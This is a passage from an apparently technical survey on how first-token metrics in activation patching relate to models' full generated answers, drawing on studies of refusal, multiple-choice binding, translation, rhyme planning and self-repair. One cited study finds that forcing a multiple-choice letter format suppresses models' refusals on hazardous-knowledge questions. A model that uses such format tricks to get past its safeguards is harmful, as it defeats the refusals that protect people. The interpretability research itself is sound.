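Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, make the strongest case for the first token. They recorded the probabilities of all possible first tokens for about 3,000 chats and used them to classify the chats as refusals, greetings, replies to thanks or ordinary answers. Their classifier gives each new chat the most common label among the three most similar labelled chats. It was right 97% to 99.8% of the time across seven models, even though only the top 20 tokens were available for two of them. However, Kainan and Zychlinski labelled the chats by the type of prompt rather than by what the model wrote, so the classifier may partly be recognising types of request. A few of their examples suggest that the first-token probabilities also reflect the reply. Some ordinary requests were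 missing the text they referred to, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, and their probabilities were close to those of refusals because the model could not do what they asked.

A patching metric uses far less of this distribution. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't". Annotators labelled the model's complete replies to 11,000 prompts, and about 88% of the refusals fit the phrase. But the log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample, so it ranked an answered prompt above a refused one in about a quarter of pairs. The models and prompts differ from those of Kainan and Zychlinski, so the gap could have several causes, but a score for one stock phrase misses much of what the full distribution contains. Both results also come from intact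 models, and the match between opener and answer can weaken once a researcher intervenes. Foo and Lee's figure fell from 0.86 before ablation to 0.70 after it.

The choice of word list adds some uncertainty. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces refusals through attention and MLP layers with a score much like Foo and Lee's. Its refusal list includes "unable" and "won't", which rarely start a sentence, but leaves out "Unfortunately" and "No". To check that a layer favours refusal words, the paper compares the layer's effect on the real lists with its effect on 16 pairs of random lists of the same size. This rules out layers that simply have a large effect on every logit, but it can't show that the listed words stand for refusal in a given model.

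### Openers in worked solutions

The first token of a worked maths solution barely predicts whether the answer will be right. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its solutions to GSM8K problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens in turn, then let it continue normally. The top token, typically a word like "First", "Let" or "To", had an average probability of 0.653, while the 20th had a probability of 0.000013, about 50,000 times lower. Solutions were correct 87.69% of the time when they began with the top token and 85.41% when they began with the 20th.

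In the earlier identity for behaviour rates, b(t) is almost the same for every opener, so a patch can have a large effect on the first token and almost none on accuracy. A patch would have to change the logit difference between the top token and the 20th by about 10.8 to make them equally likely, which is more than any ablation in Foo and Lee's study changed the margin. Even if a patch moved all of the top token's probability to the 20th, accuracy would fall by only 2.3 percentage points, provided the patch did not also affect how the model continued. A researcher who ranked components by their effect on "First" or "Let" would mostly find components that choose introductory words.

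The opener did affect other aspects of the solution. Kim and No removed the first token from each solution and measured how much the remaining texts differed in meaning. Solutions that all began with the 20th most likely token were more varied than solutions the model sampled in the usual way, and spreading the openers evenly over the top 20 gave the most variety. A first-token metric might therefore help someone study how a model approaches a problem, but not whether it gets the answer right. Training also made a difference for Gemma4-31B, whose accuracy declined with less likely openers in the base model but stayed nearly flat in the version trained to follow instructions.

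### What a one-letter answer adds

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the first token is the whole answer. But choosing that letter takes a step that writing the answer out does not, because the model has to work out both which option is right and which letter belongs to it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separates these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, using prompts that list four options and end with "Answer: (", so that the next token is the letter.

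Wong and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to identify the correct option at various points in the prompt. They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the correct option's letter might change from A to C. Right after the last option, in the middle layers, the probes still identified the correct answer's position in the list but no longer its letter. Close to the point where the model answers, they identified the letter but not the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first picks an option by its content and only later binds that choice to a letter.

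Wong and colleagues also patched the activation components that the probes relied on, copying them from a clean run into a corrupted one. They scored the result with the usual 0-to-1 formula, using the logit of the correct letter in place of the logit difference. The patch had almost no effect at the word "Answer" or right after the last option, where the probes could already decode the model's choice. Its effect rose sharply at the final bracket, the last token before the letter. The model may pick an option earlier and only look up its letter at the bracket, so someone relying on the patching scores alone could mistake the lookup for the choice.

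Patches at earlier positions could still change the letter if they targeted a simpler signal, which indicates whether the option the model has just read is correct. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues swapped the correct letter with another between the two prompts. Copying this signal between options with the same letter scored 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen3-8B, while copying it between options with the same text scored −0.01 and 0.05. The effect therefore followed the letter, even though the signal was at the end of the option's text.

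Components that bind an answer to its letter could rank high in a multiple-choice experiment but have no role in free text, where an answer such as "white" needs no letter. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work that found "correct letter heads", attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer. These heads look like good candidates for such components, but Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream and leave open whether choosing an answer and binding it to its letter involve different heads.

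The letter format can also remove the behaviour that a researcher wants to study. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two models questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, in both free-text and multiple-choice form. The models refused a substantial share of the free-text questions, but when they had to pick a letter, the most likely token was almost always A, B, C or D, even for questions they usually refused. Whether a model picked the correct letter did not correlate significantly with how often it refused the free-text version. A circuit study based on the letters would have found almost no refusals to explain.

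Epifantsev and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that produce the answer letters in Llama-3.1-8B, ranking heads by how much they add directly to the logits of all four letters. They ablated the top ten heads on questions that the model usually refuses in free text. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I", which they treated as a sign of refusal, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. The one-token score found heads that matter for the one-token answer, and the rise in "I" suggests that picking a letter competes with refusing. But after the ablation, the model was still far more likely to answer with a letter than to start a refusal, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

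### Scores for words the model will not write

Researchers who evaluate models have already noticed a gap between first-token scores and written answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that first-token scores heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote. The scores were also more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers, and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) made small changes to the questions and found that the written answers were more stable than the first-token scores. The two methods were equally stable only when their answers matched, which happened with just one of the models, Mistral.

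*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways in which first-token scores can fail to reflect a model's answer. The model may begin with "I believe the answer is A", so the letter comes after the scored token. Or it may begin with a valid letter that means something else, as in "A possible answer could be C". In the second case, a patch that makes the model more likely to open with the article "A" would look like one that makes it favour option A.

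Sampled text can disagree with the score even when the score is read at the right position. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to test whether models use the right pronouns for people, links the minimum rate of disagreement to the probability of the most likely next token. For example, if that token has a probability of 0.6, sampling will pick a different token 40% of the time.

A score can also look normal when the model is about to output a token that isn't being scored. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed replies. The quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was one of those letters. It answered the quoted question first and gave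 the forecast afterwards. The five allowed numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 still produced a forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, those forecasts predicted whether a reader was right no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.49. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the number became the natural next token and the AUROC rose to 0.62. The improved forecasts still had slightly larger squared errors than predicting 50% every time. Deleting the instruction from the quoted question also stopped the Qwen3 models from answering that question first, which shows that the instruction was the cause.

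The logit difference can have the same problem, because it ignores the combined probability of its two tokens. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probability of all the allowed first tokens, looking at the model's top choice, and reading the text it generates from that token. They also check that the options start with different tokens in the actual prompt. For Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so no first-token score could have distinguished them.

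A score can still be useful when its tokens have a low total probability. Guo and colleagues also tested a common measure of a model's confidence, the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ in each of the three Qwen3 models, because the models were about to write the label "(A)" or "(B)" instead. The probability of "True" alone predicted correctness slightly worse than chance, but comparing "True" with "False" at the same position, which ranks answers exactly as their logit difference would, gave an AUROC of 0.86.

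## Where the patch is applied and how long it lasts

Two experiments can patch the same component and use the same metric but differ in how long the patch lasts. One might patch the component only at the last token of the prompt, while the other continues patching it as the model generates its answer. If both patches start at the last prompt token, a first-token metric can't distinguish them, because the model predicts the first token of its answer under identical conditions. The results can differ only in the text after that token.

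### What a single patch leaves behind

In every layer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens to set its attention weights, then takes a weighted sum of those tokens' values. A token's keys and values don't change once computed, so the model stores them in the "KV cache" and reuses them for each new token.

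Suppose a researcher overwrites the residual stream at the last prompt token, at the output of layer 15 in a model whose layers run from 0 to 33, and then lets the model write:

1. Layers 16 to 33 process the altered vector, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from the result.
2. Each of those layers also computes a key and a value from the altered vector and stores them. The keys and values from layers 0 to 15 stay as they were.
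3. The model appends the token it has chosen and processes it normally, starting from that token's ordinary encoding. From layer 16 up, its attention heads can read the altered keys and values.
4. Every later token goes through the same process.

The patch can therefore affect a later token either through the stored keys and values or through the tokens the model has generated in between. A patch at the output of the last layer leaves the stored keys and values unchanged, so it can only affect later tokens by changing the first token of the answer. Such a patch also gets the maximum score on a first-token metric, because copying the vector that produces the logits copies the other run's prediction exactly.

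To get small models to reason step by step, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, altered only the stored keys and values. After the model had processed the prompt, they added a fixed vector to them at one position in every layer, then let generation run normally. Stored keys and values affect only later tokens, so they appended a neutral token, such as a newline, and generated the first prediction from it. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on GSM8K. The method does not reliably improve accuracy, but it shows that altered keys and values can influence an answer without any direct change to the tokens being generated.

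### One position or every step

An every-step patch also changes the activations of each new token. It is usually an ablation or steering, which adds a vector to push the output towards some property. Swapping in activations from another run is awkward because once the two runs' outputs differ, their positions no longer correspond.

If a one-position patch changes an answer, the activation at that position and layer carried information that can redirect the rest of the text. If it changes nothing, the model may have the same information at other positions. If ablating a component at every step changes an answer, this shows that the component matters at some point during generation, but not when. The component might have no role in the first prediction, like component U in the "forty two" example. The ablation might also have damaged the text in general. Belitsky and colleagues point out that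 repeated interventions build up across layers and tokens, so a small change at each step can add up to a large one.

Steering experiments suggest that intervening at a single position can be enough to control a range of behaviours. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared steering at the last prompt token alone, over five tokens, and throughout generation. The experiments covered four models and five tasks, including safety, politeness and the format of the final answer to a maths problem. Steering one token often retained much of the control achieved by steering throughout, and it did less harm to accuracy. This held even for the answer format, which appears only after written reasoning. Steering throughout gave stronger control in some cases. Zhu and Zhu also chose the steering strength separately for each duration, so the comparison did not hold strength constant.

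Their analysis of a single attention head shows why strength matters. Suppose steering adds a vector with strength λ at a set of positions S, and the head gives position i the attention weight aᵢ. Adding the same vector at just one of those positions, j, has about the same effect on the head's output if its strength is

$$\beta^* = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If a head attends equally to 128 positions, each steered at strength 0.1, steering only one of them would take a strength of 12.8 to have the same effect on the head's output. The match is exact if the added vector doesn't alter the attention weights. A one-position intervention can therefore fail because it is too weak, even at a position that later tokens attend to. A patch that swaps in an activation from another run has no adjustable strength, because the size of the change is set by the difference between the two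 runs.

Zhu and Zhu could not tell whether the effect lasts because of the altered internal states or because of the text the model has already written. Teacher forcing could help separate these explanations, because with the text fixed, a one-position patch can change later predictions only through the stored keys and values.

### Translation: English first, content one layer later

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) report the most detailed layer-by-layer study of how patching one position affects full outputs. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Both prompts end with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the residual stream at that colon from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and let the model write the whole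 translation by greedy decoding. The patch was active only while the model produced the first token.

A patch of this kind could supply the meaning of the sentence or just a general push towards a language. To distinguish these, Qian and Scherrer used four donors: the good run on the same sentence, a good run on a different sentence, the average over all good runs, and the average difference between good and bad runs, which they added to the existing activation. Only the first contains the meaning of the sentence being translated.

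The table gives results for Gemma-3-4B on six pairs of directions in which the good run translates into English. The numbers are gains in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation, which here is the English one.

| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 31.8 |
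| Average difference, added | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Patching at layer 16 switches the output to English whichever sentence the donor came from, so the patch carries the language but not the sentence's meaning. At layer 17 it also carries the meaning. Qian and Scherrer showed this with pairs that share a target language, where no switch is possible. At layer 16, the same-sentence donor was only 0.43 points better than the different-sentence donor. At layer 17, the same-sentence donor improved the translation by 1.79 points, while the different-sentence donor made it worse by 2.35.

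They then repeated the experiment with a one-token metric, using Belebele, a reading test available in many languages. Each question has four options, and the model answers with a single letter. They chose questions that the model gets right in one language and wrong in another. With the same-question donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With a different question or the average as the donor, it levelled off around 0.25, the level expected from guessing.

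This is some of the best evidence that a one-token result can transfer. Content arrives at the same layer whether the score is for one letter or a complete translation. But Qian and Scherrer patched the whole residual stream, so the two scores agree only on a layer and a position, and the heads or MLP layers that bring the content there could still differ between the tasks. The kind of content may also differ. The donor prompt contains the same question in another language, so the patch may copy the chosen letter, which Wong and colleagues found that models tend to look up just before answering. Layer 17 might be where the last position gathers whatever it needs from the rest of the prompt.

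Two other models showed the same order at different depths.

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13, so the first two stages are harder to separate.

The last column needs careful reading because the patch rarely switched outputs between related languages. When the good run translated into Swedish and the bad one into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, at most 12% of Gemma's outputs were identified as Swedish at any layer. The figure for Russian and Ukrainian was 8%. Patching this position could still change the output language, since a patch at the same layer switched 76% of outputs when the good run translated into English.

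A first-token metric would probably have given a different impression. In the late layers, the vector at the last position does distinguish the related languages, and near the top of the network it almost determines the first token. A patch there would make the first prediction look almost exactly like the Swedish run's, but the rest of the translation would usually stay in Nynorsk. One likely reason is that the prompt still names Nynorsk and contains five example translations into it. The patch does not change the keys and values of those tokens, and every new token can attend to them. Qian and Scherrer warn more generally that a failed patch does not show that a signal is absent from the model, because other positions may carry it.

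The switch to English, in contrast, persists after a very late patch. At layer 32 the same-sentence donor still gained 31.5 points, although hardly any layers remained to store altered keys and values, so the effect must depend mostly on the text. A first word in English presumably leads the model to continue in English, whereas "Det" can begin a sentence in either Nynorsk or Swedish. The same patch at the same position can therefore redirect the whole answer or lose its effect after a word, depending on how much the first word constrains what follows.

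It is still unknown whether a fixed response and a generated one identify the same layers, although Qian and Scherrer collected the data for this comparison. For every layer and donor, they generated a greedy translation and computed the teacher-forced likelihood of the reference translation in the bad run's language. But their layer-by-layer results are all based on the generated translations. They mention the likelihood only once, to explain why they patched the last token: when two directions shared a source sentence, patching that sentence's tokens left the likelihood of the reference unchanged.

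Reference likelihood and free generation will probably disagree somewhat. If a patch switches the output to English but the metric scores a fixed Chinese reference, the first tokens of the reference become less likely. Later tokens may recover once the model has some Chinese text to continue. The likelihood would then understate a switch that free generation shows in full.

The translation sweep on Gemma also took far more compute than the reading test, with a median of 25 GPU-hours per pair of directions compared with 0.3 to 0.8 GPU-hours for the reading test.

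### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

In the translation study, the patch comes immediately before the text it affects, but in a rhyming couplet the gap is longer. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model has to end the next line, about eight tokens later, with a rhyme such as "night". In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where the model keeps the information it needs for this. They ran it on two versions of the first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied the residual stream at one position from the second run into the first. They then measured the share of patched completions that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear."

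They patched either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, in 14 models from three families. The table shows the results of patching every layer at that position at once, for the four largest-scale cases of interest. Each figure is based on 100 completions.

| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
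| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. Patching its layers one at a time showed the rhyme information moving there from the last word. Patches at the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30, about where patches at the newline began to work. The newline patches peaked at 63% in layer 33. This pattern arises because an early patch at the last word changes the stored keys and values that the newline later reads. After layer 30, the newline already contains the rhyme information, so a patch at the last word comes too late to change it. The estimates are rough because they rest on five pairs of prompts, and the 63% has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%.

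Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, had found much the same by steering 23 models at a single token. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all of them, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Even in those two models, it worked slightly less well than steering at the last word, probably because later tokens can also read the rhyme directly from the unaltered last word.

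A metric on the prediction right after the patch could easily miss all of this. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the opening of the second line is already given ("and hoped that"), so the model does not choose the word that follows the newline. When it does choose, the first words often suit either rhyme. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, the normal second line is "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering towards words like "light" changes it to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Both versions start with the same two words, so a first-token metric could be close to zero for an intervention that changes most of the line.

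The same example shows that one-token metrics can work if the researcher knows which token to score. Maar and colleagues looked for points in the second line where steering Gemma2 9B changed the next-token prediction a lot, and measured the logit difference there. After "And stood for years, enduring", the normal model favours "every trick" and the steered model "sun and rain". Patching the steered activations into just two attention heads recovered 89% of the change in logit difference in this couplet, and between 59% and 93% across the four couplets tested. These heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they significantly affect the prediction at only a few positions, usually near the end of the second line. A researcher who scored only the opening of that line would have little reason to include them in a circuit.

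A model's plan for a later word can affect the very next token through grammar. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". They found internal features that represent the planned word, and removing them made "an" less likely. Removing them had almost no effect on prompts where the correct article was "a", perhaps because "a" is more common and the model would write it anyway. A next-token metric can therefore detect a plan only if the plan changes that token, and may miss it even when the correct word depends on the plan, if the model would have chosen the same word by default.

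Scoring the right behaviour isn't always enough either, as Ma and Rui found when they searched for the heads behind the newline effect. When they patched one head at a time at the newline, none had a measurable effect on the rhyme. They then ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word, and patched the top ones together. Patching one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching five shifted the rhyme in 46% of completions. A path patch restricted to the route from the last word through those five heads reached 57%, close to the 63% for the whole residual stream. Ranking heads by their individual effects would have missed all five, even though the metric measured the rhyme itself.

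### What adding up over positions hides

Many automatic methods for finding circuits discard information about position, because they score each edge (a connection between two components) at every token of the prompt and then add up the scores. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. An edge that scores +4 at one position and −4 at another gets a total of 0. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of ten positions gets a total of 5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 4 at the one position where it matters. Either problem could affect an edge that carries information about a rhyme through a newline.

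To see how often this happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Compared with summing each edge's scores over all positions, summing absolute scores, which can't cancel, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Ranking each edge by its best single position changed 17.5%. Using the same method on different subsets of the data changed less than 4%, so chance does not explain the gap. The metric was the same logit difference throughout, so the larger changes came only from how positions were treated.

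Their own method scores each edge separately at each position and also scores edges between positions, which the usual approach leaves out. When a head at one token attends to an earlier token, the method estimates the effect of changing the earlier token's key or value, or the current token's query. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than a given one, the resulting circuits were as faithful as those from the usual method but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

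Combining scores from different prompts requires positions that play the same role in each. Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", which can vary in length but must appear in the same order. They still measure the result at one token after the prompt, so the method shows where in the prompt a component acts but not where in an answer. Extending it to generated text would require spans that recur across answers. That looks feasible for couplets, where every second line ends in a rhyme, but much harder for explanations or worked solutions, where the same step can come early, late or not at all.

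## How generated text can bypass or undo an intervention

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, which creates a causal path that doesn't exist when the model makes only one prediction. Suppose a researcher ablates a head in layer 28 of a 30-layer model. Within one forward pass, only the few components after that head can compensate before the model computes its logits. But if the model writes some reasoning before it answers, each new token passes through every layer, starting with the first. The first 28 layers can then use what the model has written, and the answer may no longer need the ablated head.

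The same path can also carry an intervention forward, so that a small change at the start becomes a large one by the end.

### Repair within a forward pass

Models can also compensate for an ablation before they generate any text. Wang and colleagues saw other heads take over from the three name movers in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

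McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer, replacing its output with one from another prompt, and recompute the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. For the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

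Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn to compensate for disabled components because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model also compensates but was trained without dropout, so something else must cause the behaviour in that model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

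$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Ablating a head that had been helping sometimes even improved the prediction.

Part of this repair doesn't require any other component to react. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

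$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

For example, if a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 10 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rescaling by 2% therefore offsets nearly 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less of it after the ablation. The neurons involved vary by prompt.

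All of this compensation happens before the model computes its logits, so a next-token ablation score already includes it. The score can understate what a head does in the intact model, but it correctly measures how the prediction changes without the head. It cannot include compensation that depends on text the model has not yet generated.

### Heads that a model needs only for direct answers

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of a model bypassing an ablation through the text it generates. They showed models two example pictures with a made-up name, such as "XXX", and asked which of two other pictures was also an XXX. Both examples might show a row of three shapes, with a large one between two small ones. One candidate, the "relational match", repeats this pattern with new objects. The other reuses objects from the examples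 but breaks the pattern. The model answers "A" or "B".

To find the heads behind this choice in Gemma-4-26B, Minegishi and colleagues used a standard one-token patch. For each head, they copied the output at the position that predicts the letter from a prompt where the relational match was B into one where it was A, and measured the change in the logit difference between A and B. Most heads had almost no effect. Head 12 in layer 28, near the top of the 30-layer network, favoured the relational match most, and patching it lowered the difference by 1.02.

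They then set the output of the strongest heads to zero and asked the same questions with two different prompts, telling the model either to answer immediately or to think step by step first. The table shows how often the model chose the relational match.

| Heads set to zero | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
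| Three strongest relational heads | 50% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 60 answers to 30 questions, each asked once with the candidates in each order. The ablation applies to every forward pass, so the heads stay off while the model reasons. The one-token metric correctly identified heads that the model needs to answer immediately, but the model could do without them once it wrote out its reasoning.

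The model may have scored 50% by guessing or by always writing "A", which would give exactly 50% because each question appears in both orders. This test had no control with random heads, so general damage might explain some of the drop. The perfect scores after reasoning make that less likely, since a badly damaged model would presumably reason badly too. The ablation may still do some harm, because with 60 correct answers out of 60, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, or nearly 10% if the two orders of a question count as one observation.

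Minegishi and colleagues do not determine how the model reaches the answer without these heads. It may describe each picture in words, such as "small, large, small", and then compare the descriptions as text. When it writes the final letter, it may only need to copy a conclusion it has already stated.

How much the heads matter in practice would then depend on how often the model reasons before answering. If it does so in a share q of its replies, and the ablation doesn't change q, the figures in the table imply an overall loss of

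$$0.5\,(1 - q)$$

when the three heads are off. The loss is 50 percentage points if the model always answers immediately, but only 5 points if it reasons first in 90% of replies. The one-token score for each head is the same in both cases.

### The same heads in a longer answer

An ablation can remain effective even when the model writes a long answer. Minegishi and colleagues also tested the relational heads on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The model saw the grids as images and wrote its answer as rows of numbers, one per cell. Zeroing each model's three strongest relational heads lowered accuracy more than zeroing three random heads, both for Gemma-4-26B on 66 puzzles and for Gemma-4-31B on 80.

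This is evidence for transfer, because heads found through a choice between two letters also affected a much longer output on a different task. But the control is fairly weak. The random heads came from anywhere in the network apart from the strongest relational and object-matching heads. The relational heads in Gemma-4-26B are in layers 19 and 28, and Minegishi and colleagues selected them for their large effect on an output, so intervening on them might do more damage on any task. A better test would compare them with equally influential heads from the same layers.

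The results also depend on how accuracy is measured. The intact Gemma-4-26B solved about 23% of the puzzles exactly, and exact solutions fell to nearly zero under every ablation, including the random ones. Minegishi and colleagues therefore measured the share of correct cells and gave a grid of the wrong shape a score of zero. This measure can detect smaller differences, but the near-zero rate of exact solutions suggests that removing any three heads disrupted the model considerably.

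The ARC result is compatible with the perfect scores after written reasoning. The numbers in a grid are the answer itself, so writing them gives the model little opportunity to work out the rule in words first. Minegishi and colleagues also wrote the ARC prompt to ask for concise output and left out the instruction to think step by step, partly to make the effect of the ablation easier to see. It is still unknown whether written reasoning would make up for the missing heads on ARC.

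### Whether answers depend on the written reasoning

A model can get around an ablation this way only if its answer depends on what it wrote. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried to measure that dependence by patching. They gave models a question followed by a rationale and recorded the log-probability of a reference answer. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the rationale's tokens with activations from a prompt that had no rationale. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the rationale.

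If D_r is the fall in log-probability from patching the rationale and D_c is the fall from the control patch, their index is

$$\frac{D_r - D_c}{D_r + D_c}$$

The index is zero when it would otherwise be negative or when both falls are tiny. For example, falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of inference, the index averaged over layers ranged from zero for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained for reasoning, scored 0.082, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. On 20 GSM8K problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, an older chat model, was zero for five problems and reached 0.868 at its highest. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues say low values may mean that the models reach their answers without relying on the rationale.

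That interpretation needs caution because, as the paper notes, information from the rationale may already have moved to later tokens in an earlier layer, in which case patching the rationale's tokens in a later layer would have no effect. The rationales were also part of the prompt, so the experiment did not test text the models had generated. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the index was almost always zero, but the "rationale" there was just the sentence "Let's think step by step", which contains nothing that could help with the answer.

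The head ablation in Gemma-4-26B is more convincing evidence that an answer can depend on written reasoning, because the model itself wrote the text that restored the relational choice. The result covers only one model and one task.

### A patch that starts a solution

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) shows how the effect of a one-position patch can grow as the model continues generating text. When told to answer GSM8K problems with only the final number, Llama-3.1-8B got 8.7% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 19.8%, compared with 84.6% and 89.2% when they wrote out their reasoning.

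For each problem, the experiment saved the residual stream at every token of the model's written reasoning. It then ran the direct-answer prompt and, in one layer, replaced the residual stream at the prompt's last token with the vector saved from one reasoning token. From there, the model generated up to 400 tokens by greedy decoding. The experiment repeated this for every reasoning token and about half the layers.

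At least one patch produced the right answer for more than 99% of the problems, including most of those where the original reasoning had gone wrong. With so many attempts per problem, that figure says little about a typical patch. The average success rates are more informative:

| Layers patched | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late | 30.0% | 33.8% |

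Patching Qwen's last layer raised the success rate from 19.8% to an average of 35.3%, the best result for any single layer. A patch there can only act through the first token of the answer, so changing that token was enough to produce the improvement. In one example from Llama's last layer, the patched model begins with the word "increases" and writes a short, correct solution to a problem about the profit on a house. Its original step-by-step reasoning had given the wrong profit.

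The patches worked best when they got the model to write out a solution. In Llama, 62.5% of the patches that led to full reasoning gave the right answer, compared with 10.8% of those that led to just a number. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the patched activations contain information for solving the problem. But some of these activations may only trigger reasoning, and the model then solves the problem from the question in its prompt.

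The results for different parts of the reasoning fit this second explanation. In Llama, patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for patches from the last quarter. When the model could generate enough tokens, patching from one fixed relative position and layer in the first quarter solved 80% of the problems, close to its normal accuracy with written reasoning. When it could generate fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter solved the most problems, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

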